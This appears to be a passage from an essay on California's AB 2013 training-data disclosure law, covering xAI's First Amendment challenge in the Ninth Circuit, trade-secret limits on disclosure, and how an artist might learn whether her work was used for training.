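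Under the First Amendment, American courts usually allow the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. California says its summaries fit this category. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state calling them "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models. xAI wants the court to apply its strictest test, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Judge Bernal used a test of medium strictness. Sokhansanj warns that a broad victory for xAI could endanger other AI transparency laws, along with familiar disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

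The specification gap is also a legal weakness. xAI argues that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers, and a reader of the summaries posted so far might agree. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court may allow some disclosure requirements and block others. In November it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports.

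People have an interest in knowing whether a company trained a model on their work or medical details, and researchers need to know whether test questions were in the training set. CAIDP adds that removing certain data may be the best safeguard against models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so. AB 2013 doesn't specifically require developers to disclose such removals either, and a company can answer the law's item on data cleaning by saying it used "a variety of techniques".

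Open Future (2024), a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information when the public has a legitimate reason to want it. That seems right, because some of this information would help a competitor much more than the rest. Few members of the public need the exact proportions of code, books and web pages in a training set, and a regulator could see them in confidence. Knowing what annotators earned, or whether the company had permission to use private messages, would do little to help a rival build a better model.

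The illustrator's question is harder. A website that told her whether a drawing was in the collection would help her without revealing the rest, but a competitor could submit a million web addresses and reconstruct much of the list. The company could limit searches to people who show that they own the work. This would protect most of the secret, but it would mean a lot of paperwork for an artist with thousands of drawings.
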